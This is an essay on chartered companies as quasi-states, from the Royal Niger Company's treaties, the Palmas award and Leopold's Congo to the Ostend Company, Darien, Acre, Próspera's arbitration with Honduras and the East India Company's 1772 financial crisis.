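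A grant or treaty of this kind contained promises to the local ruler, usually of money, protection or respect for his laws. Companies often broke these promises, and the ruler could enforce them only if he had soldiers or some other way to hurt the company. The document was also evidence of title that the company could show to other Europeans. Companies looked after this evidence because those Europeans had navies that could threaten their claims.

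### The Niger treaties

The Royal Niger Company is a good test of this distinction because it had hundreds of treaties and very few soldiers. Its founder, George Goldie, merged the British firms trading on the lower Niger in 1879 and asked for a charter two years later. The government refused, partly because it feared a quarrel with other European states and partly because the firm looked too poor to govern. Goldie raised more money, ruined his French competitors in a price war and bought them out by October 1884. Meanwhile, his agents collected treaties with local rulers, eventually more than 400. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European states negotiated their claims in Africa, Britain used Goldie's position on the river to keep the region in its sphere. He received his charter in 1886. Goldie had used African treaties to help him get a charter, whereas the East India Company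 already had one when it sought grants in Asia.

Many of the treaties were printed forms with blanks for the names. In one common version, the chiefs ceded their whole territory to the company forever, and the company agreed to respect their laws and pay for land it used. Goldie and the British diplomats had promised in Berlin that trade on the river would be open to all. But the company used licences, tariffs and the treaties to shut out everyone else, including Africans who had traded there for generations.

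Germany was the first to challenge the treaties. In 1885 the German explorer Eduard Flegel set out to win agreements from the sultan of Sokoto, the most powerful ruler in the region, but Joseph Thomson, working for Goldie, got there before him. The company claimed that Thomson's treaty gave it full rights along the Benue, the Niger's main tributary. The sultan, who received an annual payment under the treaty, seems to have thought that he was taking tribute from foreign traders. The difference hardly mattered to the company as long as Germany accepted the company's version. A few years later the company deported a German trader, Jacob Hoenigsberg, for defying its customs rules in Nupe, further up the Niger. The emir of Nupe denied having given his country away. The German government took up the complaint, and in 1889 the British government sent an official, Claude MacDonald, to find out what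 the company had been doing.

Local rulers had already objected to the company's reading of its treaties. Their objections got an official hearing in London when a rival European state repeated them for its own reasons.

The French challenge was more dangerous. In Borgu, west of the Niger, the company relied on a treaty with the king of Bussa, whom it described as overlord of the whole country. The French answered that the real overlord lived at Nikki. Goldie evidently thought this might be right, because he hired Frederick Lugard, a British officer, to get a second treaty at Nikki, which Lugard did in November 1894. A French expedition arrived later that month, got its own treaty and disputed whether the king had agreed to Lugard's. In 1897 French troops occupied Bussa.

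The Royal Niger Company could not remove the French soldiers. The British government raised a new regiment under Lugard and, in 1898, negotiated a border that gave Bussa to Britain and Nikki to France, despite Lugard's treaty. In 1899 it revoked the company's charter and took over its territory for £865,000. The treaties had some value while the European powers were negotiating borders, but once France sent soldiers, only another state's soldiers could enforce them.

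### The Island of Palmas award

In 1928 the Swiss jurist Max Huber had to decide the legal effect of two and a half centuries of such agreements, in a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over Palmas, an island about two miles long between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States had acquired the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island. An American general who landed there in 1906 was surprised to find a Dutch flag. The Dutch government relied on contracts that the Dutch East India Company had made from 1677 onwards with princes of the nearby Sangi islands, who accepted the company as their overlord and agreed to keep other Europeans out.

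Huber wrote that international law had to regard the company's acts as "entirely assimilated" to acts of the Netherlands. The title the company had built up therefore belonged to the Dutch state, even though the company had been gone for more than a century.

Huber held that contracts between a state or chartered company and "native princes or chiefs" outside the community of nations were not treaties and could not create the rights and obligations that treaties create. He described such a contract as a way of organising a colony internally, with some autonomy for its inhabitants. But the law still had to take the contracts into account as facts, and they helped to show that the Dutch had acted as rulers of Palmas, continuously and without protest, for a very long time. Spain had done little beyond discovering the island, so Huber awarded it to the Netherlands.

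Under this reasoning, a European claimant could use the ruler's signature against another European claimant, but the ruler gained no rights he could enforce. The companies had used their treaties in much the same way all along.

The award is weaker evidence of what people thought in 1677. Huber ruled in it that an old act should be judged by the law of its own time, but his distinction between members of the community of nations and everybody else was a nineteenth-century idea. The legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz argued in the 1960s that Europeans had earlier dealt with Asian rulers as sovereigns and regarded their agreements as real treaties. The company's prostration before Aurangzeb also suggests that it did not treat his grants as having only indirect effects.

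Huber's view has still lasted. In 2002 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Nigeria and Cameroon over the Bakassi peninsula, which Britain had signed over to Germany in 1913. Nigeria argued that Britain had no right to do so, because in 1884 Britain had promised to protect the rulers of Old Calabar and had not acquired their land. The court cited the Palmas award and held that Britain was entitled to fix the border.

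### Whether the rulers had agreed

Many of these rulers did not know what they had signed. Lugard, who carried treaty forms for the Imperial British East Africa Company before he worked for Goldie, wrote in his diary that no man who understood the form would sign it. He added that the promise to defend chiefs against their enemies was a lie, since the company had neither the intention nor the troops to keep it.

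The best-documented case is the mineral concession on which Cecil Rhodes founded the British South Africa Company. In October 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, put his mark to a document giving Rhodes's agents all the minerals in his kingdom in exchange for 1,000 rifles, ammunition and £100 a month. Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted, reported that the agents had also promised to bring no more than ten white men to dig and to obey the king's laws, but the document did not include these promises. When Lobengula learned what it contained, he wrote to Queen Victoria to repudiate it. The Crown granted Rhodes a charter in October 1889 anyway, and in 1893 the company conquered the kingdom. More than twenty years after Lobengula's death, the Privy Council ruled that the company did not own the land.

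Better translation would not have protected rulers who had no means of enforcing their treaties. Jaja, who ruled the trading state of Opobo in the Niger delta, refused to sign a British treaty of protection in 1884 until the consul explained in writing what "protection" meant. The consul replied that the queen did not want his country or his markets. Jaja then had the article on free trade struck out. He continued to control the palm-oil trade, as the treaty now allowed, and in 1887 another consul invited him to a meeting, took him away on a warship and had him deported. Jaja dealt with the Crown's officials rather than with a company, but he fully understood his treaty and still could not enforce it.

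Although everyone knew the emperor's grant of 1765 was a fiction, it did restrain the company a little, though not to the emperor's benefit. To keep its title in Bengal believable, the company had to maintain a nawab, deal with Dutch and French complaints through him and avoid announcing that it ruled. These courtesies were meant for other European governments and Parliament, both of which could do the company real harm, and the company cut back on them as soon as it judged that this audience no longer mattered. Lobengula's repudiation also depended on its audience, and it failed because the British government, for which his letter was meant, preferred Rhodes.

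Aurangzeb could enforce his own grants, but few later rulers could. The rest had only the protection that a third party chose to give them.

### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the nearest modern equivalent, but the balance of force is reversed. Próspera has no army, and the territorial ruler is a state with police, courts and a seat at the United Nations. In 2013 Honduras amended its constitution and passed a law allowing "employment and economic development zones" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials), which could write many of their own rules and run their own courts and tax systems. Honduras Próspera, an American company, applied to set one up in 2017. Its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the main brief in its case against the state, says that Honduras guaranteed the legal framework for fifty years and repeated the promise in a stability agreement with the company in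 March 2021.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency later that year after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law but never finished repealing the constitutional provisions. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the beginning. Honduras Próspera objects that Castro's government had packed the court. The framework's origins were also questionable. An earlier court struck down a similar scheme in 2012, Congress dismissed four of the judges that December, and the reconstituted court approved the ZEDEs in 2014.

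In December 2022 the company filed a claim over the repeal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, without first going to Honduran courts. It brought the claim under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, and asked for about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. Honduras argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts first, citing a declaration it made when it joined ICSID in 1988. The arbitrators rejected this argument in February 2025. Foster, in *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, calls the attempt unprecedented.

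Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a state's withdrawal does not end the cases already pending against it. Mason (2026), in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, dates Honduras's return to 16 August 2026 and interprets it as a message to foreign investors.

The claim has shrunk a great deal. Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) puts it at $1.6 billion as of April 2026, although some newspapers were still printing the older figure in June. Honduras had asked the arbitrators to rule on its objections to their jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. One objection was that Próspera had not been set up in accordance with the ZEDE law. The arbitrators refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because they could not separate that question from the merits, including how Honduras had behaved when the zone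 began. France argued in much the same way against the company's treaties in Borgu, looking for a defect in how an inconvenient grant had been made.

The zone has carried on in the meantime. In its brief, the company seeking damages concedes that Honduras has "still" stopped short of forcing the zone to close. This is believable, since the company has no reason to understate what the state has done to it. The company also complains that Honduras has interfered with the zone's operations and damaged its fundraising and its efforts to attract businesses. That is plausible too, but the company has an obvious interest in saying it. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), from June, describes the zone as consolidating its hold on Roatán despite the court's ruling.

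The state left the buildings alone but reacted sharply when the zone tried to exercise a power of government. In September 2026 Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The office that represents the Honduran state in court had been considering talks (Lopez, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, 2026), but within days it filed a criminal complaint against two men connected with the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. The head of the office argued that after the 2024 ruling no appointment made under the zone's authority was legally valid (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). The day after the complaint, the zone asked for talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

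Nobody has settled what the ruling means for what is already there. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council also called for talks that September, and that its director described the judgment as only a starting point. The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to see the investments. The politics may also be changing. Castro left office in January 2026, and by late October Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a left-wing account hostile to the zones, reported a new push for them and popular protests against it.

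A private jurisdiction that loses its grant can therefore keep quite a lot. Próspera still has its buildings, its staff and its contracts with anyone willing to honour them. But it can no longer get Honduran officials to treat its decisions as law, and it has no force to compel them. By contrast, the East India Company stopped paying the emperor in the 1770s and kept Bengal because nobody could take it away.

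Próspera's American investors can seek compensation through international arbitration if Honduras breaks its promises, a remedy that no eighteenth-century company needed. Muhammad Ali, by contrast, could not enforce the company's promises to him in an English court. Honduras may have left the zone open partly because closing it would strengthen the investors' case. But this protection also depends on states, because it comes from a treaty between Honduras and the United States. A company whose home state had no such treaty could not have brought the same claim.

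Honduras Próspera is asking the arbitrators for restitution, or for money if they don't grant it. Under the trade agreement, arbitrators who order a state to return property must let it pay damages instead. Honduras could therefore lose the case completely, pay the award and still refuse to let the company govern any part of Roatán.

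## Recognition by other states

Other states decided for themselves whether to accept a company's right to trade or govern in a territory. A company could hold a valid charter from its home state and a grant from the territorial ruler and still lose its ships to a foreign navy, because neither document bound other states. Rivals that refused recognition seldom had to destroy the company themselves, because they could put pressure on the government that had authorised it, which usually had other aims it valued more than the company.

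### Two theories of recognition

International lawyers have long disagreed about what recognition does. Under the constitutive theory, recognition creates a state, so a territory that nobody recognises is not a state in law, however firmly its government controls it. Lassa Oppenheim, whose 1905 treatise became a standard English textbook, wrote that a state becomes an international person "through recognition only and exclusively." Under the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain factual conditions, and other governments merely acknowledge that it does.

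The usual criteria for statehood come from the Montevideo Convention, which the United States and a number of Latin American governments signed in 1933. Under the convention, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states, but its political existence does not depend on recognition.

If recognition creates states, the same territory can be a state for France and not for Brazil, and a government that nobody recognises seems to owe its neighbours no legal duties. Most lawyers therefore prefer the declaratory theory. But recognition still matters under that theory, because the fourth Montevideo criterion is the capacity to enter into relations with other states, and a government can hardly do that if they refuse to deal with it. Practice does not always follow the declaratory theory either. The white-minority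 government of Rhodesia controlled its territory for more than a decade after 1965, but no state recognised it, because the UN Security Council had called on all states not to.

Both theories are about states, and few companies claimed to be states. Most only wanted other governments to accept the charter as a valid licence and to treat the company's wars and treaties as those of the home state. Still, the theories suggest different outcomes for companies. If governments judged by actual control, they should have dealt with a company that held ports, land and people as they would with any ruler. If a company's status depended on acceptance by other governments, a company without it should have struggled whatever it held, and a company with it might have ruled before it controlled very much.

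### The Ostend Company

The Southern Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, passed from the Spanish to the Austrian branch of the Habsburg family after the War of the Spanish Succession. Merchants in the port of Ostend soon began sending ships to Asia, and in December 1722 Emperor Charles VI chartered a company to take over the trade for thirty years. It had a capital of 6 million guilders in 6,000 shares, each costing more than twice what an average household earned in a year. In 1726 the company declared a dividend of 33 per cent.

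Its success came from cheap Chinese tea. Dhondt writes in *Delenda est haec Carthago* that the company controlled half of Europe's tea imports in 1725–26. Dreijer, in *Bargaining for Shelter*, puts its share of the tea trade at Canton at almost 30 per cent over its few years of operation. Both figures could be right, since Dhondt's is for the two best years. The common claim that Ostend ships carried half of western Europe's tea for the whole decade from 1719 is harder to believe. It usually comes with the claim that the English company carried about as much, which would leave nothing for the Dutch and the French.

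Dreijer doubts that the company was a company-state. Its charter gave it no right to make war or treaties and forbade it to own territory overseas. Baguet (2015) reports in *Politics and commerce* that the emperor did let the directors run two trading posts in India and lent them money to build there. But the British and the Dutch objected because they denied that the emperor could license the trade at all, not because they opposed a new government in Asia.

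This put Dutch lawyers in an embarrassing position. A century earlier Hugo Grotius had defended the Dutch East India Company by arguing that the high seas were open to every nation, and the company now needed to argue the opposite. Abraham Westerveen, a former company lawyer, and Jean Barbeyrac, a law professor who had translated Grotius into French, conceded that the sea was free by nature but argued that a ruler could sign away his subjects' right to use it. In their view Philip IV of Spain had done this in the Treaty of Munster in 1648, when he recognised Dutch independence and agreed that the Spanish would not extend their existing navigation in the East Indies. Philip had also ruled the Southern Netherlands. Charles VI had received those provinces on the same terms as the Spanish kings, and he had confirmed the trade clauses of Munster in the Barrier Treaty of 1715. Barbeyrac compared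 him to an heir who accepts an estate and refuses to pay its debts.

Patrice de Neny, an official of the emperor in Brussels, and Jean Du Mont, the imperial historiographer, replied that free navigation belonged to natural law and that the Dutch could not acquire a monopoly of it. They also argued from the text of the treaty, which let "Spaniards" keep the East Indian navigation that they had in 1648. The people of the Southern Netherlands had none then, because their own king had forbidden it, so they could not be the Spaniards whom the treaty meant. The only ban on them, they argued, was domestic, and the king's successor could lift it without asking foreigners.

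Both men also questioned their opponents' own standing. Neny claimed that the Dutch Republic was not sovereign and that the Dutch were still the emperor's vassals, since no emperor had ratified the Treaty of Munster. Du Mont accepted the Republic but found its company "inconceivable", because at most a thousand private persons, nearly all of them townsmen subject to their local magistrates, had formed a republic in Asia that most princes there feared. His description of a company-state and his objection to it were both reasonable, but the Dutch company had been fighting and signing treaties in Asia for more than a century, and nobody stopped dealing with it because of his argument.

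In 1725 the Ostend merchants gained what looked like a decisive legal advantage when Philip V of Spain made peace with Charles VI and signed a commercial treaty with him. The treaty opened Spain's colonies to the emperor's subjects and recognised their trading posts in the East Indies. Since an earlier Spanish king had closed the sea by treaty, Philip could presumably reopen it the same way. Dhondt thinks this destroyed the Dutch case.

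The treaty gained the company recognition from Spain, but it made the company's position worse by uniting other states against it. France had so far refused to join the quarrel. One French official had written that the harm to France was distant and that a war would cost more than it could gain. But the alliance between Austria and Spain led France to join Britain and Prussia in an opposing alliance that September, and the Dutch followed. Dreijer calls the emperor's Spanish treaty a strategic mistake.

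By 1728, when the powers met at Soissons, the legal argument hardly mattered. Karel Filips Pattijn, who had written in the company's defence, reported that the delegates admitted the emperor's right was clear but said that convenience entirely favoured the Dutch.

Dhondt resists the conclusion that law gave way to force. In his account, diplomats after the Peace of Utrecht of 1713 regarded the balance of power as a higher norm and set aside any treaty between two states that upset it. Many of them probably did reason this way. But the norm was not much use to the company, because its competitors, Britain and France, largely decided what the balance required, and Britain had an East India company of its own to protect.

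Direct attacks had achieved little. The Dutch seized an Ostend ship off West Africa in 1719, the British took another off Sumatra in 1721, and Parliament forbade British subjects to invest in the company or work for it. The company still had its best years after these measures. The Dutch and English companies both wanted stronger action, but neither government would go to war in Europe over the tea trade.

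Emperor Charles closed the company himself. He had no son, and he wanted the other powers to accept his daughter Maria Theresa as heir to all his lands under his 1713 decree, the Pragmatic Sanction. In May 1727 he suspended the company's charter for seven years. In March 1731 Britain accepted the Pragmatic Sanction, and in exchange Charles permanently ended the company's trade.

The dynastic bargain explains why Charles gave way, but the refusal of recognition still mattered. Britain could demand the company's end in return for consenting to Maria Theresa's succession only because it had never accepted the company. Baguet adds that Charles gave up rather little, since the company had few supporters in Vienna. Officials of the imperial administration owned 7 per cent of the shares in 1723 and 2 per cent in 1731. Some of that fall resulted from the suspension. The Duke of Arenberg, once one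 of the largest shareholders, still held all his 120 shares in 1727 and sold them later. But even at the start the company's support was mainly in Antwerp and Ostend, where aldermen owned shares and gave it free warehouses, and these cities had no say in the emperor's foreign policy. The Dutch company was much safer, because the men who ran it also governed the towns that controlled the Republic.

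The merchants' next ventures are the best evidence of what they had lost. *The Afterlife of the Ostend Company, 1727-1745* (Dreijer, 2019) describes how the directors kept trading through Cádiz and invested in new ventures such as the Swedish East India Company, chartered in 1731. Ostend investors and officers were behind one of the first Swedish voyages, and a British warship that met their vessel near Cádiz let it go because it flew the Swedish flag. The Dutch took the same ship to Batavia on its way home, but released it after its chief merchant, Colin Campbell, protested and produced his commission from the Swedish king. Some of the same people continued the same trade with some of the same money, but they now had a sovereign whose right to license them was harder to dispute.

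A Swedish flag gave only partial protection. In 1733 British and French forces raided a Swedish trading post at Porto Novo in southern India. Sweden was also a less alarming competitor, since it was far from the main European markets and had no part in the quarrel over the Habsburg inheritance. But the contrast with Ostend is striking, particularly because the Swedish company lasted until the nineteenth century.

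### The Scots at Darien

William III authorised the Company of Scotland but later ordered his subjects not to help it. He ruled Scotland and England as separate kingdoms. In 1695 his commissioner in Edinburgh approved an Act of the Scottish Parliament that allowed the company to found colonies, build forts and make treaties in places that no European sovereign possessed. The Act also promised that the king would seek reparation from any foreign state that harmed the company.

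William complained that he had been "ill served in Scotland" and dismissed the ministers responsible. The English Parliament threatened the company's London directors with impeachment, and English investors withdrew the £300,000 they had promised. When the company tried to raise money in Hamburg in 1697, William's envoy warned the city not to deal with it. The Scots went ahead with £400,000 of their own subscriptions.

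About 1,200 people sailed in July 1698 and reached Darien, on the Caribbean coast of Panama, in November. Spain claimed the whole isthmus. The Scots replied that no Spaniards lived there and that the local leaders had welcomed them and signed treaties. England's Board of Trade, which advised the king on the colonies, had privately reported in 1697 that Spain had never possessed that stretch of coast, and had recommended that England occupy it before the Scots did.

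As later with Ostend, the merits of the claim did not help the settlers. William was negotiating over who would inherit the Spanish empire and did not want a quarrel with Spain, whose ambassador protested to him about the colony. Early in 1699 his government told the English colonies not to help the Scots, and in April the governor of Jamaica forbade anyone there to trade with them or write to them.

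Disease was a separate and probably larger cause of the colony's failure. Fever and dysentery had been killing settlers for months, at worst about ten a day, before news of the governor's ban arrived in May. The settlers' provisions were bad, and nobody nearby wanted to buy the goods they had brought. The survivors were also expecting a Spanish attack when the news came, and they abandoned the colony in June. A second expedition found the place deserted, reoccupied it, and surrendered after a Spanish siege in the spring of 1700. Roughly 2,000 people died in the two attempts.

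Darien might have survived its losses if it had been resupplied. Virginia had also lost most of its early settlers, and it survived because ships kept arriving with food and more people. The nearest places that could have supplied Darien were English, and William had closed them to the Scots. Spain's refusal to accept the colony might have mattered much less if the Scots had been able to buy provisions in Jamaica.

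When Scotland and England united in 1707, England paid Scotland £398,085, part of which repaid the company's shareholders with interest. The terms of union also dissolved the company.

### The syndicate that leased Acre

By 1900 European companies had taken over large parts of Africa, and Brazil was determined to prevent anything similar in the Amazon. Acre, a forest region rich in rubber, belonged to Bolivia under an 1867 treaty, but most of its inhabitants were Brazilian rubber tappers, and the practical way in was by river through Brazil.

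Bolivia had trouble governing Acre, so in 1901 it leased the territory to the Bolivian Syndicate, a group of mainly American investors. For thirty years the syndicate was to collect the taxes, keep 40 per cent of them, and maintain a police force and armed boats. Many company-states had started with fewer powers. The lease was also more secure in law than most of the African treaties companies had used, because a recognised government had granted it knowing its terms in full.

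The Brazilian government accepted at first that Acre was Bolivian, but it would not accept a company exercising government powers there. It protested to Bolivia, withdrew a commercial treaty that was awaiting approval, and in 1902 closed its rivers to Bolivian trade. Whatever its contract allowed, the syndicate could not easily bring in supplies or ship out rubber.

The settlers were a more immediate obstacle. In August 1902 they rebelled under José Plácido de Castro, a former soldier, and by the end of January 1903 they had forced the main Bolivian garrison to surrender. The syndicate never governed Acre. It would have met this resistance even if every state had recognised its lease, because the people it intended to tax and police were armed and did not want it. In that respect Acre is a better example of the labour constraint than of non-recognition.

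Yet in February 1903, with the rebels already in control of Acre, Brazil paid the syndicate £110,000 to give up its contract. The foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, was worried that Washington or London might take up the investors' claim. The leaseholders could not enter the land, so their lease was worth something only because a powerful government might one day enforce it. That November Bolivia ceded Acre to Brazil in return for £2 million, some small pieces of territory and a promise to build a railway.

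In the other two cases, the objecting states worked through the ruler who had authorised the company. Brazil first tried this with Bolivia, then bought out the company when that failed.

### Leopold's Congo

In 1884, by contrast, Leopold II of Belgium obtained recognition for the International Association of the Congo, a private body that had no charter from any state and controlled very little. It belonged to Leopold personally, and the Belgian government had no part in it. From 1879 the explorer Henry Morton Stanley had built a string of stations along the Congo River for him, and Leopold's agents had collected treaties from several hundred chiefs. But the Association had no settled borders, and Portugal, with British support, claimed the mouth of the river.

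Leopold began with the United States, which had no territory at stake. Henry Shelton Sanford, a former American minister to Belgium, lobbied Congress and President Chester Arthur on his behalf, emphasising free trade and the suppression of slavery. Leopold's supporters had to show that a private association could be sovereign, so they pointed to Liberia, which an American charity had founded, and to Sarawak, where an English family ruled as rajahs. On 22 April 1884 the United States recognised the Association's flag as that of a friendly government. In return, the Association promised to charge no duties on imports and to let foreigners buy land.

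The next day Leopold promised France first refusal if the Association ever sold its possessions. This concession to France also gave Britain and Germany a reason to keep the Association going, because the Congo might become French if the Association went bankrupt.

Germany recognised the Association in November. Bismarck, the chancellor, did not trust Leopold, and had written "swindle" in the margin beside one of his claims. But he wanted German merchants to trade in the Congo without paying duties, and Leopold agreed that this right would survive any transfer of the territory. At the Berlin Conference that winter, Bismarck helped persuade Britain by hinting that he might otherwise obstruct its claim on the Niger, which Goldie's treaties supported. Britain recognised the Association in December, and most of the other powers had followed by the time the conference ended in February 1885. Later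 that year the territory became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its sovereign. It was more than seventy times the size of Belgium, and neither he nor his agents had seen most of it.

The Ostend Company had offered its rivals only competition, but Leopold offered each power something it wanted. Several of them most wanted to keep one another from taking the Congo. A weak private owner who promised open trade suited them better than a strong state that might not. This also explains why they did not look closely at whether the Association governed anything.

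He soon broke the bargain. In 1890 he persuaded the powers to let him charge import duties after all, and from 1891 he reserved the rubber and ivory of enormous areas for his own state and a few favoured companies. His officials took hostages and mutilated people to make villagers collect the rubber, and a great many people died. None of the powers responded by declaring that the Free State had ceased to exist. After years of campaigning, mainly in Britain and the United States, Belgium took the territory from its king in 1908. Britain withheld recognition of the transfer until 1913 to press the Belgians for reforms. Governments had recognised Leopold within a few months on the strength of his promises, but they found it much harder to act when he broke them.

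### How much depended on acceptance

The Congo is the clearest support for the constitutive theory. In 1884 the Association would have failed at least two of the Montevideo tests, since it had no defined territory and not much of a government. Recognition came first and helped it acquire both. Ostend supports the theory less directly, because the refusal of recognition led the emperor to order the company closed but did not itself close it.

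Bengal in the 1760s fits the declaratory theory better. The French and Dutch companies had to deal with the English company whether or not they accepted it as ruler, because it had the army. The nawab made this easier for them, but there is little sign that the English company's hold on the province would have collapsed without him.

The difference seems to be how much force a company had of its own. The Ostend merchants, the Scots and the Bolivian Syndicate had few soldiers or none, so they depended on other people's willingness to let them pass, sell them food or honour their papers. Rivals refused to accept these companies partly because they could do so at little risk, so looking only at such cases makes recognition seem more powerful than it was.

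Having a home state made a company more vulnerable in one respect, because the state could give the company up in exchange for something else, as Charles VI did. Leopold's Association had no home state that could give it up, but it also had no government to negotiate for it or send a warship. Leopold had to secure recognition from one power after another by making promises about trade and territory.

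Some people now hope to found a country without an army or a king. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposed in his 2022 book *The Network State* that an online community could acquire land in many places and gradually become a country. He defines a network state as a community that crowdfunds territory and "eventually gains diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states." A community with the members, money and land but no recognition is, in his terms, only a network archipelago. By this definition, a network state still depends on other states, and automation is supposed to remove that dependence.

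He plans to win recognition by having the community grow too large for governments to ignore, and publish a continuous census of its population, income and property as evidence. He expects a small state to recognize it first, and points to governments that have already made deals with technology firms or online communities, such as El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. Leopold also started with a government that had nothing to lose, the United States, and Germany followed within seven months.

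The powers in Berlin did not regard any African ruler of the Congo as a sovereign whose objections counted. A network state, however, would be buying land inside countries that already have recognised governments, and any state that recognised it would be siding against those governments. One or two small states might recognise it for money. But Taiwan and Somaliland suggest that a few recognitions need not lead to many more, even for places with armies and a continuous territory, which Srinivasan's archipelago would lack.

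## Access to home courts and markets

Like other company-states, the East India Company collected taxes far from its shareholders. Its revenue came in rupees in Bengal, but its dividends and most of its debts were due in pounds in London, five months away by sea. To turn rupees into pounds, the company needed buyers, lenders and courts at home, and its access to all of them depended at least partly on the state.

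### How rupees became pounds

The company sent most of the money home as goods. Its officials in Calcutta spent tax revenue on cotton and silk cloth, or shipped silver to Canton to buy tea, and the company auctioned the cargoes in London. Nobody else could legally import Asian goods into Britain, so only smugglers sold them for less. The Dutch company held similar auctions in Amsterdam and five smaller ports.

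Both companies rarely issued new shares, and borrowed while they waited for ships to arrive and goods to be sold. The Dutch company's capital stayed at about 6.4 million guilders for almost two centuries, and the English company's at about £3.2 million for much of the eighteenth century. Investors who wanted their money back sold their shares. The English company raised cash by selling bonds, up to a limit Parliament set, and by borrowing from the Bank of England. The Dutch company borrowed in Amsterdam against goods it had not yet auctioned.

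Company officials sent their private fortunes home by bill of exchange. An official who had made 80,000 rupees in Bengal could pay them into the company's treasury in Calcutta in return for a bill ordering the directors in London to pay him about £9,000 at a later date. The Calcutta office could use the silver to buy more goods, but the directors had a new debt, which they could pay only if the goods sold.

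### The crisis of 1772

In 1771 the company raised its dividend to 12.5 per cent, which cost about £400,000 a year. It owed the government another £400,000 a year under the deal over Bengal's revenue. According to *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009), people who followed the company's affairs grew uneasy in the summer of 1771, when they realised that its officials in Bengal had issued bills far beyond the limits set in 1768 and 1769.

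The company had plenty of tea to pay these debts but could not sell it. American Heritage's *1772 Two Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* puts the unsold stock at 18 million pounds in weight, and *The Regulating Act for India, 1773* puts it at 15 million. The second account adds that about 85 per cent of the tea in America was smuggled Dutch tea. The company later valued the tea it lost at Boston at roughly two shillings a pound. At that price, its unsold stock would have brought in £1.5 million to £1.8 million, though selling it all at once would have lowered the price.

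Credit disappeared in June 1772, when Alexander Fordyce, a London banker who had lost heavily by betting that the company's shares would fall, fled to France and his bank failed. By the end of the month twenty major banking and trading houses had collapsed. In July the directors asked the Bank of England for £400,000 and then for another £300,000, but got only part of it. American Heritage recounts that they borrowed from the Bank again in September, planning to repay the loan from a sale of goods later that month. They had to postpone most of the sale because there were so few buyers. The company could not pay when the loan fell due, and on 29 October the Bank refused to renew it.

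When Clive obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes for the East India Company in 1765, he predicted a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million, twice what the company owed its shareholders and the government together. But the company spent much of the revenue on its army, and in 1769 and 1770 a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population.

Even a full treasury in Calcutta would have been little help by October. A request for money sent in July would have reached Bengal around the end of the year, and the reply could not have reached London before the following spring. Bengal was short of silver, so Calcutta would mostly have sent more cloth for the company to auction, when it already could not sell the goods it had. Officials in Calcutta could not send a bill of exchange either, since that was an order for London to pay.

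The company therefore turned to the government for a loan. Some histories say it received £1.5 million and others £1.4 million. Lord North proposed the larger figure in 1772, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, and the government lent the smaller in 1773, according to *The Tea Act*. The loan carried 4 per cent interest, and the company could not pay a dividend above 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. The company had borrowed from the government before without accepting any oversight, but this loan came with the Regulating Act. The government also had its own money at stake, because under a 1769 agreement the company would stop paying it £400,000 a year if the dividend fell to 6 per cent, as it did at the end of 1772.

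Parliament also tried to find the company more customers. The directors suggested abolishing the American duty of threepence a pound on tea. North refused because he wanted to preserve Parliament's right to tax the colonies, but he let the company ship tea there directly. In December 1773 colonists threw 340 chests of it into Boston harbour. The National Archives' *Request for compensation for the Boston Tea Party* reproduces the letter in which the company asked the government to pay for them. Even with Parliament's permission to sell in America, the company depended on colonists being willing to buy its tea.

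The crisis is only partly evidence that the company depended on the state. The tea buyers and the Bank's directors were private people, although the Bank held a charter of its own. The buyers did not want the company's tea, and the directors refused to lend because they doubted it could pay. The company depended on the state for its monopoly and, once no other lender was left, for a loan.

A default in London would have ruined the company's shareholders and the officials in Bengal who had put their savings into bills on London. It would not have stopped tax collection in Bengal, where the company paid its soldiers out of local revenue. But those officials ran the government and the army there, and they needed the company to stay solvent at home to get their savings back.

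The Dutch company ran into similar trouble a few years later. Britain went to war with the Netherlands in December 1780, and British ships began capturing the company's cargoes. The company soon had too little to auction and could not repay its lenders. By the end of 1781 it was asking the government of Holland for protection from its creditors, while its officials in Batavia went on governing much of Java. Public loans and guarantees kept it going until the Dutch state took it over in 1796.

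### Suing the company at home

People could sue a company in London if it had warehouses and directors there. Thomas Skinner, an English merchant, went to Sumatra in the late 1650s, when the trade was briefly open to everyone. The East India Company's agents seized his ship, his goods and a small island he had acquired from the ruler of Jambi. They also refused him passage home, so he had to travel much of the way overland.

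Skinner petitioned Charles II, who tried to arrange a settlement and then passed the case to the House of Lords. The judges advised the Lords that ordinary courts could award damages for the ship and goods, even though they had been seized overseas, but could not help him with the island. The Lords heard the whole case themselves and in 1668 awarded him £5,000.

The company objected that the Lords had no right to try a case that had not begun in a lower court. It never claimed to be a sovereign immune from suit. It complained to the House of Commons, which welcomed a chance to challenge the Lords. The Commons had Skinner arrested, and the Lords imprisoned the company's deputy governor, Sir Samuel Barnardiston. The quarrel held up parliamentary business until 1670, when the king persuaded both houses to erase the case from their records. Skinner never got his money. His case showed that a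 victim could pursue the company in England, and that political allies could help the company when this happened.

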